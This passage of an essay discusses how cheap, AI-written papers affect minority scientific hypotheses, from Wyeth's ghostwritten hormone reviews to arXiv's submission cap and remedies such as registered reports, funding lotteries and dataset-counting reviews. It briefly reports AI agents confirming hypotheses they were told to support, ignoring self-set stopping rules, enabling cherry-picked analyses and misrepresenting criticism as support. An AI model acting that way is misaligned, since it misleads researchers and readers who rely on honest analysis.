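The drug company Wyeth used a large number of publications to promote Premarin and Prempro, its hormone treatments for menopause symptoms. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) describes this promotion using about 1,500 documents from lawsuits over breast cancer, in which Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness. Between 1997 and 2003, a firm called DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on these drugs for Wyeth, along with more than 50 conference abstracts and posters.

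DesignWrite worked in stages:

1. It wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
2. It added Wyeth's comments and sent the approved draft to the scientist who would appear as the author.
3. It added the scientist's comments, if there were any.
4. It helped to submit the article to a journal.

Some scientists insisted on contributing more. One asked whether the arrangement would make them "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer".

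In 1997 Wyeth assigned DesignWrite 20 review articles at $20,000 each. Reports of clinical trials cost $25,000 each. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the named authors received money for the articles. In 2002 Wyeth's managers told its publication committee to produce more favourable publications and to publish at least one study a month.

Reviews were valuable to Wyeth partly because US law bars companies from advertising drugs for unapproved uses but does not count medical journal articles as advertising. DesignWrite's articles suggested that hormones might help prevent Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and wrinkles. One planning document included an instruction to identify gaps in the data and "Fill the gap with review papers". Wyeth was paying for text where it had no evidence, and LLMs have made such text cheap to produce.

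In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found that the combination of hormones in Prempro increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke. The combination reduced fractures but did not prevent heart disease. *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues, 2011) reports that about half of US gynaecologists still distrusted the trial nearly a decade later. *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, repeats Fugh-Berman's conclusion that marketing in journals had "almost certainly contributed" to millions of women taking hormones they did not need.

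That conclusion is plausible, but nobody has measured the contribution. Hormone therapy was already popular in the 1980s, before DesignWrite began this work. Some doctors also had scientific reasons for doubt, and researchers still debate how far the trial's results apply to women who start treatment soon after menopause. Fifty papers are a small part of a large literature, but a few reviews can be very influential, as Greenberg found in the muscle disease literature.

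### What lawsuits leave out

Both cases became public because people sued. Court documents are good evidence of what a company intended, but they are a poor sample of funded research. Ghostwritten articles that never become part of a lawsuit mostly stay hidden, and few people investigate failed campaigns. The glyphosate review is also atypical because it is among the 0.1% most cited papers, although Kaurov told AgFunderNews that it was "just a random paper" for studying ghostwriting.

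Suppose 200 companies each commission a ghostwritten review, and two of the reviews happen to become standard references. A historian who studied only those two would conclude that ghostwriting works, although it had failed 99% of the time. A stronger study would compare drugs whose makers commissioned many reviews with similar drugs whose makers commissioned few, and check whether doctors' opinions of the drugs differed despite equally good evidence. Researchers would need internal records from all the companies, not just those that were sued.

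### A climate paper credited to Grok 3

In March 2025, a group of dissenters used AI to argue against the consensus that carbon dioxide from human activity is the main cause of global warming. Their paper, *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*, appeared in the journal *Science of Climate Change*. Its first author is Grok 3 beta, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The four human authors include Cohler; David Legates, a retired professor from the University of Delaware; and Franklin Soon, whose listed affiliation is a high school.

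Robert Malone, known for contrarian views on Covid-19, promoted the paper in a post that drew more than a million views, according to the news agency report on TerraDaily. A copy also appeared among the documents on the Alaska Legislature's website. Neither fact shows how many people read the paper.

Experts interviewed by the news agency said that the paper relied on references other scientists contest. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, criticised the journal's peer review and argued that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for errors. It added that a single paper does not outweigh decades of evidence. An environmental scientist quoted in AFP's *Experts flag AI-generated paper as new twist in climate denial* (2025) objected that language models "do not have the capacity to reason". That objection is less convincing now that AI systems have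 proved major theorems, but the other criticisms do not depend on it.

The paper's conclusion probably owes more to the people who directed the model than to the model itself, although supporters presented the paper as the work of a neutral machine. This inference rests on Hausfather (2025), who found in *Consensus machines* that Grok was surprisingly consistent in giving scientifically accurate answers to questions from people on X, even though its developers had tried to shift its outputs towards their own ideology. Claude Code similarly declared support for a hypothesis when told to look for such support.

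A chatbot developer can have a wider influence than any author, because a change to the chatbot can affect the answers given to everyone who asks, without anyone publishing a paper. EHN's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views* reports that a newer version of Grok often set discredited views against mainstream climate science after its developers adjusted it to seem more "politically neutral".

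The climate paper shows that AI can help dissenters reach the public, but there is no sign that it persuaded climate scientists. Their reluctance to accept its hypothesis is not crowding out, because they have strong evidence against it. The case is also not a good test of whether AI helps dissenters without money, because fossil fuel companies have supported doubts about climate science for decades.

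### The price of a paper and the price of a result

Wyeth paid $20,000 each for reviews that would cost very little to draft today. In 2024, Sakana AI reported in *The AI Scientist* that its system could turn an idea into a complete machine learning paper, with small experiments, for less than $15. At that price, the $400,000 Wyeth spent on its 20 reviews would pay for more than 26,000 papers.

Serious research with AI is much more expensive. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had examined HAWK for two years before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it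 the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). One result was enough to persuade them because they could check the attack themselves.

Large companies can also produce sound results in bulk. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses this proof, which came with a version that Lean can check. Mathematicians still need time to understand the proof, however. If there were 300 results and each took a specialist a week to understand, one person would need about six years to get through them.

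OpenAI could also count on experts to pay attention. A little-known mathematician with 300 equally good results would need more than twelve years to post them all on arXiv under its new limit of two papers a month, and might still struggle to find readers.

The people who would have to read this work are worried about their own future. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before October 6, so the survey does not measure the effect of OpenAI's release. Some who expect to leave may stay, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But if many young mathematicians do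 leave, fewer people will be left to take up unfashionable approaches, however easy it becomes to produce papers.

### Who gains when papers get cheaper

One view is that cheap writing helps poor dissenters most, because companies like Wyeth could already afford ghostwriters, while a researcher without a budget can now get similar help. The glyphosate retraction offers some support. Kaurov and Oreskes, neither of them a toxicologist, persuaded a journal to withdraw one of the most-cited papers on glyphosate. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that AI had "heavily helped" the research, because nobody could have read every paper, policy document and Wikipedia edit. But they were hardly outsiders, since they had a foundation grant and Oreskes is a well-known Harvard professor. On the other side, Borgert and colleagues disclose that they also used AI, to search the literature and assemble their first draft.

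The opposite view is that data, computing power and reputation still determine who is heard. Monsanto and Wyeth could pay for as much writing as they wanted, but they still needed respected scientists to put their names on it. The glyphosate review was written without access to competitors' confidential studies, and an LLM would not have changed that. A dissenter who needed something like the HAWK project would have to find $100,000. The leading AI companies also have stronger models they have not released.

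Suppose a dissenter has $1,000 to spend on papers and a sponsor has $1 million. At $20,000 a paper, the dissenter can afford none and the sponsor 50. At $15 a paper, the dissenter can afford 66 and the sponsor about 66,700. Anyone who searches for the dissenter's view can now find it in print, but only 0.1% of the new papers support it, so someone who samples the literature will rarely come across it. If each paper also needs $10,000 worth of new data, the dissenter again can't afford any, while the sponsor can still afford 99.

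The first view therefore fits best in mathematics, where a proof can succeed regardless of who wrote it. It fits less well in toxicology, where a standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats takes about two years and requires funding.

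## Remedies and how well they work

### Which dissent deserves protection

Any rule that gives unpopular hypotheses more room also helps people who manufacture doubt, as the tobacco industry did about smoking and cancer. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, tried to define when dissent harms science itself. Climate scientists, for example, have spent time answering poor objections, and attacks have made some of them wary of certain topics. On Biddle and Leuschner's account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if four conditions all hold:

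1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
3. The dissenters accept more risk to the public in order to reduce the risk to producers. Producer risk is the chance that regulators condemn a harmless product, and public risk is the chance that they leave a harmful one on sale.
4. Different people bear the two risks.

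The tobacco campaign arguably meets all four criteria. Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, does not meet them all because he had no producer to protect.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that neither this test nor any other they examined reliably identifies the dissent that people want to stop. Scientists often disagree about the standards as well as the conclusion. The dispute over the glyphosate review, for example, is partly about whether Monsanto's drafting broke authorship rules. Judgments about how severe a consequence is also depend partly on values. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that targeting bad dissent would discourage useful dissent.

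A test for harmful dissent would also miss sponsors who flood a field with papers defending the popular view, as Wyeth did for hormone therapy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann seem right that remedies should not depend on judging dissenters' motives. A more workable aim is to test each hypothesis fairly, represent it accurately in summaries, and let it lose support when the evidence goes against it. The remedies below differ in how well they serve that aim and in how much anyone knows about their effects.

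| Remedy | Stage it acts on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on submissions | Acceptance and reading | In use, with one month of totals from arXiv |
| Limits on certain kinds of paper | Acceptance and reading | In use, but the effect on hypotheses is unmeasured |
| Registered reports | Acceptance | Tested against ordinary papers, but not by random assignment |
| Partial funding lotteries | Funding | In use, with results on applicants but not on ideas |
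| Champion rights | Funding | In use, with little evidence on outcomes |
| Adversarial collaboration | Acceptance and reading | Tried in individual disputes |
| Contrasting-citation indexes | Reading and synthesis | In use, but the effect on readers is unmeasured |
| Coordinated AI suggestions | Proposal | Tested on suggested ideas, not on research |
| Counting datasets instead of papers | Synthesis | Standard in medical reviews, but the wider format is only proposed |

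### The first month of arXiv's cap

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers a month. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, so September's 40,363 submissions came to about 135 per moderator. Boboris adds that those submissions generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one in January, and in May announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

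Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At the average growth rate of the previous two years, about 2.8% a month, October would have brought about 41,500. The cap did not visibly reduce the total, but one month is too short to tell whether it slowed growth, because monthly figures vary for many other reasons.

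The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap achieves its purpose. If 21,076 people each submitted two papers, they would produce October's total without breaking the rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. He said this can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Better measures of success would be the number of papers from those authors, the share that moderators reject and how long sound papers wait.

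### Whether caps hurt outsiders or large groups more

arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. telescoper (2026), a blog about physics and astronomy, predicts that large collaborations will get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi makes the same point about paper mills, which can rotate submitters.

A cap of two papers per author per month hurts a prolific outsider more than it hurts a large group. If a researcher working alone with AI agents produces ten papers a month and a group of 20 produces 40, the lone researcher writes 20% of their combined output. Under the cap, the group can still post all 40 papers, two per member, but the lone researcher can post only two, which is less than 5% of the total. Most outsiders are not prolific, though. A dissenter who writes two papers a year loses nothing, and would gain if the cap left moderators and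 readers more time.

Rejected papers also count towards arXiv's limit, but papers that authors withdraw before publication do not. Avasthi argues that this encourages authors to hold back work that a moderator might reject. If moderators find minority hypotheses less plausible, this would affect those hypotheses more than others, although nobody has published rejection rates by type of hypothesis.

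The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* is piloting a submission limit that counts each paper against every listed author. JPART (2026) reports that submissions rose from about 45–50 a month in autumn 2023 to 119 in April 2026. The one-year pilot began in July. From 2027 an author may submit three papers a year, but must stop earlier if editors reject two of them without review. A team of six whose members sign every paper can therefore submit only three a year, the same as someone working alone.

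However, the limit on rejections could hurt unconventional authors. If editors reject 30% of conventional papers and 60% of unconventional ones without review, a conventional author has a 9% chance of having their first two papers rejected this way, while an unconventional author has a 36% chance. The journal will review the pilot in June 2027 and plans to examine rejection rates and authors' behaviour as well as the number of submissions.

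Counting every author also punishes people for their colleagues' output. A doctoral student with only one paper cannot submit it if their supervisor is already an author on three others. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that with more than three authors, a conference cannot always enforce such a limit without harming authors who stayed within it. They expect early-career researchers to suffer most. Teams could also leave a busy colleague's name off a paper to stay within the limit, which would make it harder to tell who did the work.

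Two AI conferences have tried narrower rules. In 2027, ICLR will allow each author at most one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author. The rule is meant to get people who add to reviewers' work to share it, but it restricts newcomers and not established groups. In 2026, ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, told reviewers to treat an author's other submissions as prior work. An author who splits one result across five papers then has to show what each adds to the other four, but the rule doesn't penalize an author with five different ideas. This comes closest to targeting redundant papers without restricting productive people, though it depends on reviewers noticing the overlap.

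### Limits on particular kinds of paper

Some publishers restrict certain types of paper rather than the number of papers. Many Frontiers journals will not consider an analysis of a public genetic database unless the study also confirms the result in patients or in the laboratory. The *Journal of Global Health* relies on reporting guidelines for papers that use large public databases. In October 2025, *Science* reported that several publishers had begun to treat papers on open health datasets more strictly.

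Requiring confirmation makes a paper more expensive, which should deter people who test hundreds of random links. But it also favours researchers with laboratories. A scientist who finds real support for a neglected cause in the NHANES survey may be unable to pay for a second study. A cheaper alternative is to have authors report every link they tested and every earlier paper on the same factor and condition. Readers could then correct for the number of tests, as Suchak and colleagues did for depression, and discount most of the chance findings. But authors can hide tests, and no trial seems to have compared the two approaches.

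arXiv's computer science section has restricted reviews and position papers, which argue for a point of view. Since October 2025 it has accepted them only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. The rule does not affect ordinary research papers, The Decoder notes, but arXiv may extend it to other fields. It should reduce the number of machine-written reviews that omit the same hypotheses. But a position paper is also where a minority would explain why the field is asking the wrong question, and such a paper must now satisfy reviewers before it can appear on the site.

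Limits by topic carry a greater risk. SocArXiv, a preprint site for the social sciences, turned away most papers on AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause gave moderators relief and time to write a policy. The pause applied to good and bad papers on AI models alike, although moderators made exceptions for some empirical studies of AI in society.

Avasthi proposes sorting papers by the evidence attached to them. Papers that come with raw data, code and a record of what the AI tools did would be handled faster, and software would check whether the statistics match the data. This would not penalise authors for holding unusual views or writing quickly. It remains a proposal, and it would work better for computational research than for theoretical arguments or historical case studies, which may have no data to attach.

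### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews in two steps. Reviewers first judge the question and the planned methods. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers therefore cannot reject a study because its result contradicts what they believe.

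*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for claims they doubt, and 41 of the 71 tried to replicate earlier work. But among the 30 original studies, the figure was still only 50%. Of all the remedies, registered reports have the best evidence that they get more results against accepted claims published. This matters because LLMs rarely propose null hypotheses.

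There is less evidence that registered reports help new ideas. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, had 353 researchers rate registered reports and similar ordinary papers. The registered reports scored clearly higher for rigour, but the differences in novelty and creativity could have been due to chance. The format protects unwelcome hypotheses less well than unwelcome results, because reviewers can still dismiss a hypothesis as implausible when they assess the study plan.

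AI agents also make it easier to cheat. If the data are already public, an agent can run a thousand versions of the analysis, and its user can then submit the one that worked as the plan. The format is therefore most reliable when the data don't exist yet or when a third party controls access to them. It is still better than letting an agent set its own rule for success, because outside reviewers would see the rule before the results. Self-set rules did little to restrain Claude Code in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment.

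### Drawing lots and backing a divisive proposal

In a partial lottery, a panel removes weak proposals and sometimes funds a few outstanding ones, then draws lots among the rest. Suppose a funder has 10 grants for 100 proposals. It funds the best 3, rejects the worst 57 and draws lots among the remaining 40 for the other 7 grants. A proposal ranked 30th would not be funded under strict ranking, but here it has a 17.5% chance. This is reasonable when reviewers cannot reliably tell the 30th proposal from the 10th. The researchers' 53% agreement in the TASTE study suggests that reviewers often can't.

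The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used lotteries since 2013 for grants meant for unusual ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the council's applicants. Of the 126 who answered, 63% supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but respondents were almost evenly divided on using one for other grants. The British Academy, which began using a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences in 2022, has reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners. Neither result shows whether lotteries fund more minority hypotheses or whether the funded projects succeed.

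LLMs create a new problem for lotteries because they make it easier to write extra proposals, and each eligible proposal is a ticket. In the example, a laboratory that replaces its one proposal with five acceptable variations would hold 5 of 44 tickets, raising its chance of winning at least one of the seven grants from 17.5% to about 60%. A lottery therefore needs a limit on applications. The limit should apply to whole laboratories, because large ones could get around a limit per person by spreading proposals among their members.

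A lottery treats all middling proposals alike, including those that nobody likes much. Champion rights, sometimes called golden tickets, instead let a reviewer fund one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Suppose five reviewers give a safe proposal 4 points each and give another proposal 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2. The second loses, with an average of 3.2 against 4, although two reviewers think it is excellent. With champion rights, either of those two could fund it.

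The Villum Foundation in Denmark gives reviewers such a right in its Villum Experiment programme, and hides applicants' names from them. Scientists may welcome the idea. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals, and found some preference for those that divided reviewers. The study measured only preferences, and there seems to be no good comparison of what championed and ordinary projects went on to discover. Champion rights also depend on reviewers having different opinions. If a panel took its opinions from one LLM, its members would have little reason to champion different proposals. A reviewer could also use the right to help a friend or a sponsor, so funders should at least publish who championed what.

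### Making opponents agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side. This suits minority hypotheses because an experiment is harder for critics to ignore if they helped plan it.

*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) resolved a dispute this way. Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. The two reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as facilitator and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. Kahneman's measure was better at detecting unhappiness than at separating the happy from the very happy. Each side had been partly right, which neither would have learned by publishing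 more papers supporting its own position.

A larger collaboration was less conclusive. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) recorded brain activity in 256 people to test the two theories. The results contradicted important predictions of both, but supporters of each theory kept defending it. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The project was still useful because it produced shared data that both sides have to explain.

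Neither case had a comparison group, so it is unclear how often such projects change minds. Researchers who agree to take part may also be unusually open to changing their views. The projects need someone from the majority who wants the test, so supporters of a hypothesis that everyone ignores have nobody to collaborate with. They may also lack the laboratory to do their half of the work. A funder could help by paying a prominent critic to take part.

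### Showing readers who disagrees

A contrasting-citation index lets readers see which later papers dispute the one they are reading. The best known is scite, a commercial service that uses a language model to sort citations by the sentences around them. Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues reported in *scite* (2021) that about 93% of citations only mentioned the cited work, while 6.5% supported it and 0.8% disputed it. At that rate, a paper with 100 citations would have about one contrasting citation, which a reader could easily miss in an ordinary list. Liu and colleagues found a much higher share of contrasting citations, 19%, partly because they also counted sentences that distinguished the citing paper from earlier work.

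Such an index would have helped readers of Palmer's ulcer study if later authors had criticised its staining method in print. It would have helped much less in the muscle disease literature that Greenberg studied, where supporters of the beta amyloid claim left out the critical results instead of disputing them. An index can show only criticism that someone has written down, so it will have less to show if authors let LLMs write more of their citations and the models keep presenting criticism as support.

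A tool to counter the citation bias Greenberg described would have to search for experiments that test each claim in a manuscript and list the contrary ones the author had not cited. Greenberg's simulation of a literature without such omissions suggests that this could make a large difference. An LLM could do the search cheaply, but no one has tested whether authors would act on the list.

### Giving researchers different ideas

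The other remedies assume that somebody has proposed the hypothesis. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, introduced a method in July 2026 for keeping AI tools from giving everyone the same suggestions. Their system, DivAlign, reads up to 15 of a researcher's publications and proposes five projects. An LLM scores how well each project fits the researcher, from 0 to 1. It asks whether they could carry the project out, whether they know the literature well enough to defend it, and whether it would stretch them. DivAlign then gives each researcher the project with the highest value of

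fit − 0.2 × similarity,

where similarity compares the project with the closest one that DivAlign has already given to somebody else. A project with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.62. One with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.67, so the researcher gets the second project although it fits slightly less well.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on the profiles of 95 AI researchers. They measured how similar each suggestion was to the closest match among the other researchers' suggestions.

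| Method | Similarity to the nearest suggestion | Average fit |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion from a brief profile | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Best-fitting of five, chosen separately for each researcher | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Best of five, allowing for what others received | 0.608 | 0.773 |

The last step produced more than half of the improvement and barely reduced fit. Using a stronger model without that step did not solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues generated the projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, the separately chosen suggestions became more alike, at 0.689. In 64 blind comparisons, 16 human evaluators also preferred DivAlign's sets of suggestions to those from brief profiles more often than not, for breadth, distinctness and quality.

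The evidence covers only suggested projects, which nobody carried out. An LLM judged their fit, and the 95 researchers did not rate their own suggestions. Bao and colleagues' survey suggests that scientists would prefer the ideas closest to their own. The problem may also be modest. In a pilot with 24 researchers and brief profiles, the model gave 22 distinct ideas, and only two pairs of researchers received near-duplicates. But similarity rose as Xu and colleagues added researchers, so it could be greater for a commercial chatbot that advises millions of people.

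DivAlign spreads researchers over topics near their past work, so it won't point anyone to an abandoned explanation that nobody in the community has published on. A developer could add neglected hypotheses to the pool, but somebody would have to choose them. Coordination also requires one system to track the advice given to everyone, which competing companies would be reluctant to share. Still, the result fits the simulations in which personalised advice did less harm than uniform advice. Coordination also addresses the overlap more directly than buying models from several vendors or telling a model to ignore prestige, an instruction that had limited effects on citations.

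### A review that counts datasets

Publishing more papers changes a summary only if its author, human or machine, counts papers. In medicine, the standard manual for systematic reviews, the *Cochrane Handbook*, already tells reviewers to group all reports of the same study and count them as one study. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) showed why this matters in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, which examined trials of ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery. Of the published reports, 17% were duplicates, often unacknowledged, and including them in a meta-analysis led to a 23% overestimate of the drug's effect.

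A review could extend the rule to whole hypotheses. In an invented example, 60 papers are about why vines are dying in a wine region, and 45 of them analyse the same satellite survey.

| Explanation | Papers | Independent datasets | Best evidence | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 48 | 3 | More vines die after dry summers | Water half the rows in affected vineyards and compare deaths |
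| Soil fungus | 9 | 4 | The fungus is in 60 of 80 dying vines and 12 of 80 healthy ones | Plant healthy vines in treated and untreated soil |
| Old age, with no new cause | 3 | 1 | Most of the dying vines are over 40 years old | Compare vines of the same age in unaffected regions |

Counting papers gives drought 80% of the support and fungus 15%, while counting datasets gives fungus slightly more than drought. If a company that sells irrigation equipment used LLMs to produce 40 more papers from the satellite survey, drought's share of the papers would rise to 88%, but the middle column and the last two would not change. The company could change those columns only by supplying better evidence or running a test, which would be useful to everyone.

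A funder can also use the last column to decide what to pay for. The column makes the review less likely to declare one explanation correct before anyone has run the deciding test, and it makes it possible to reject a minority hypothesis. If vines die just as often in treated soil, the next edition can report that and move the fungus to a list of rejected explanations. The table includes a row on old age because both LLMs and human authors tend to leave out the possibility that nothing unusual is happening.

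Counting datasets has weaknesses. A sponsor could collect many tiny datasets and publish only the favourable ones, as Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist did, so reviewers have to weigh each dataset by its size and methods and search for unpublished studies. Papers that hide the source of their data are hard to group. Someone must also decide which explanations are still worth considering. A fair minimum would be that at least one independent dataset favours the explanation and no better test has refuted it. Under that standard, a 1950 review of ulcers would have kept bacteria as a weakly supported possibility because of Freedberg and Barron's small study. The same standard would have excluded any claim that rested only on repetition.
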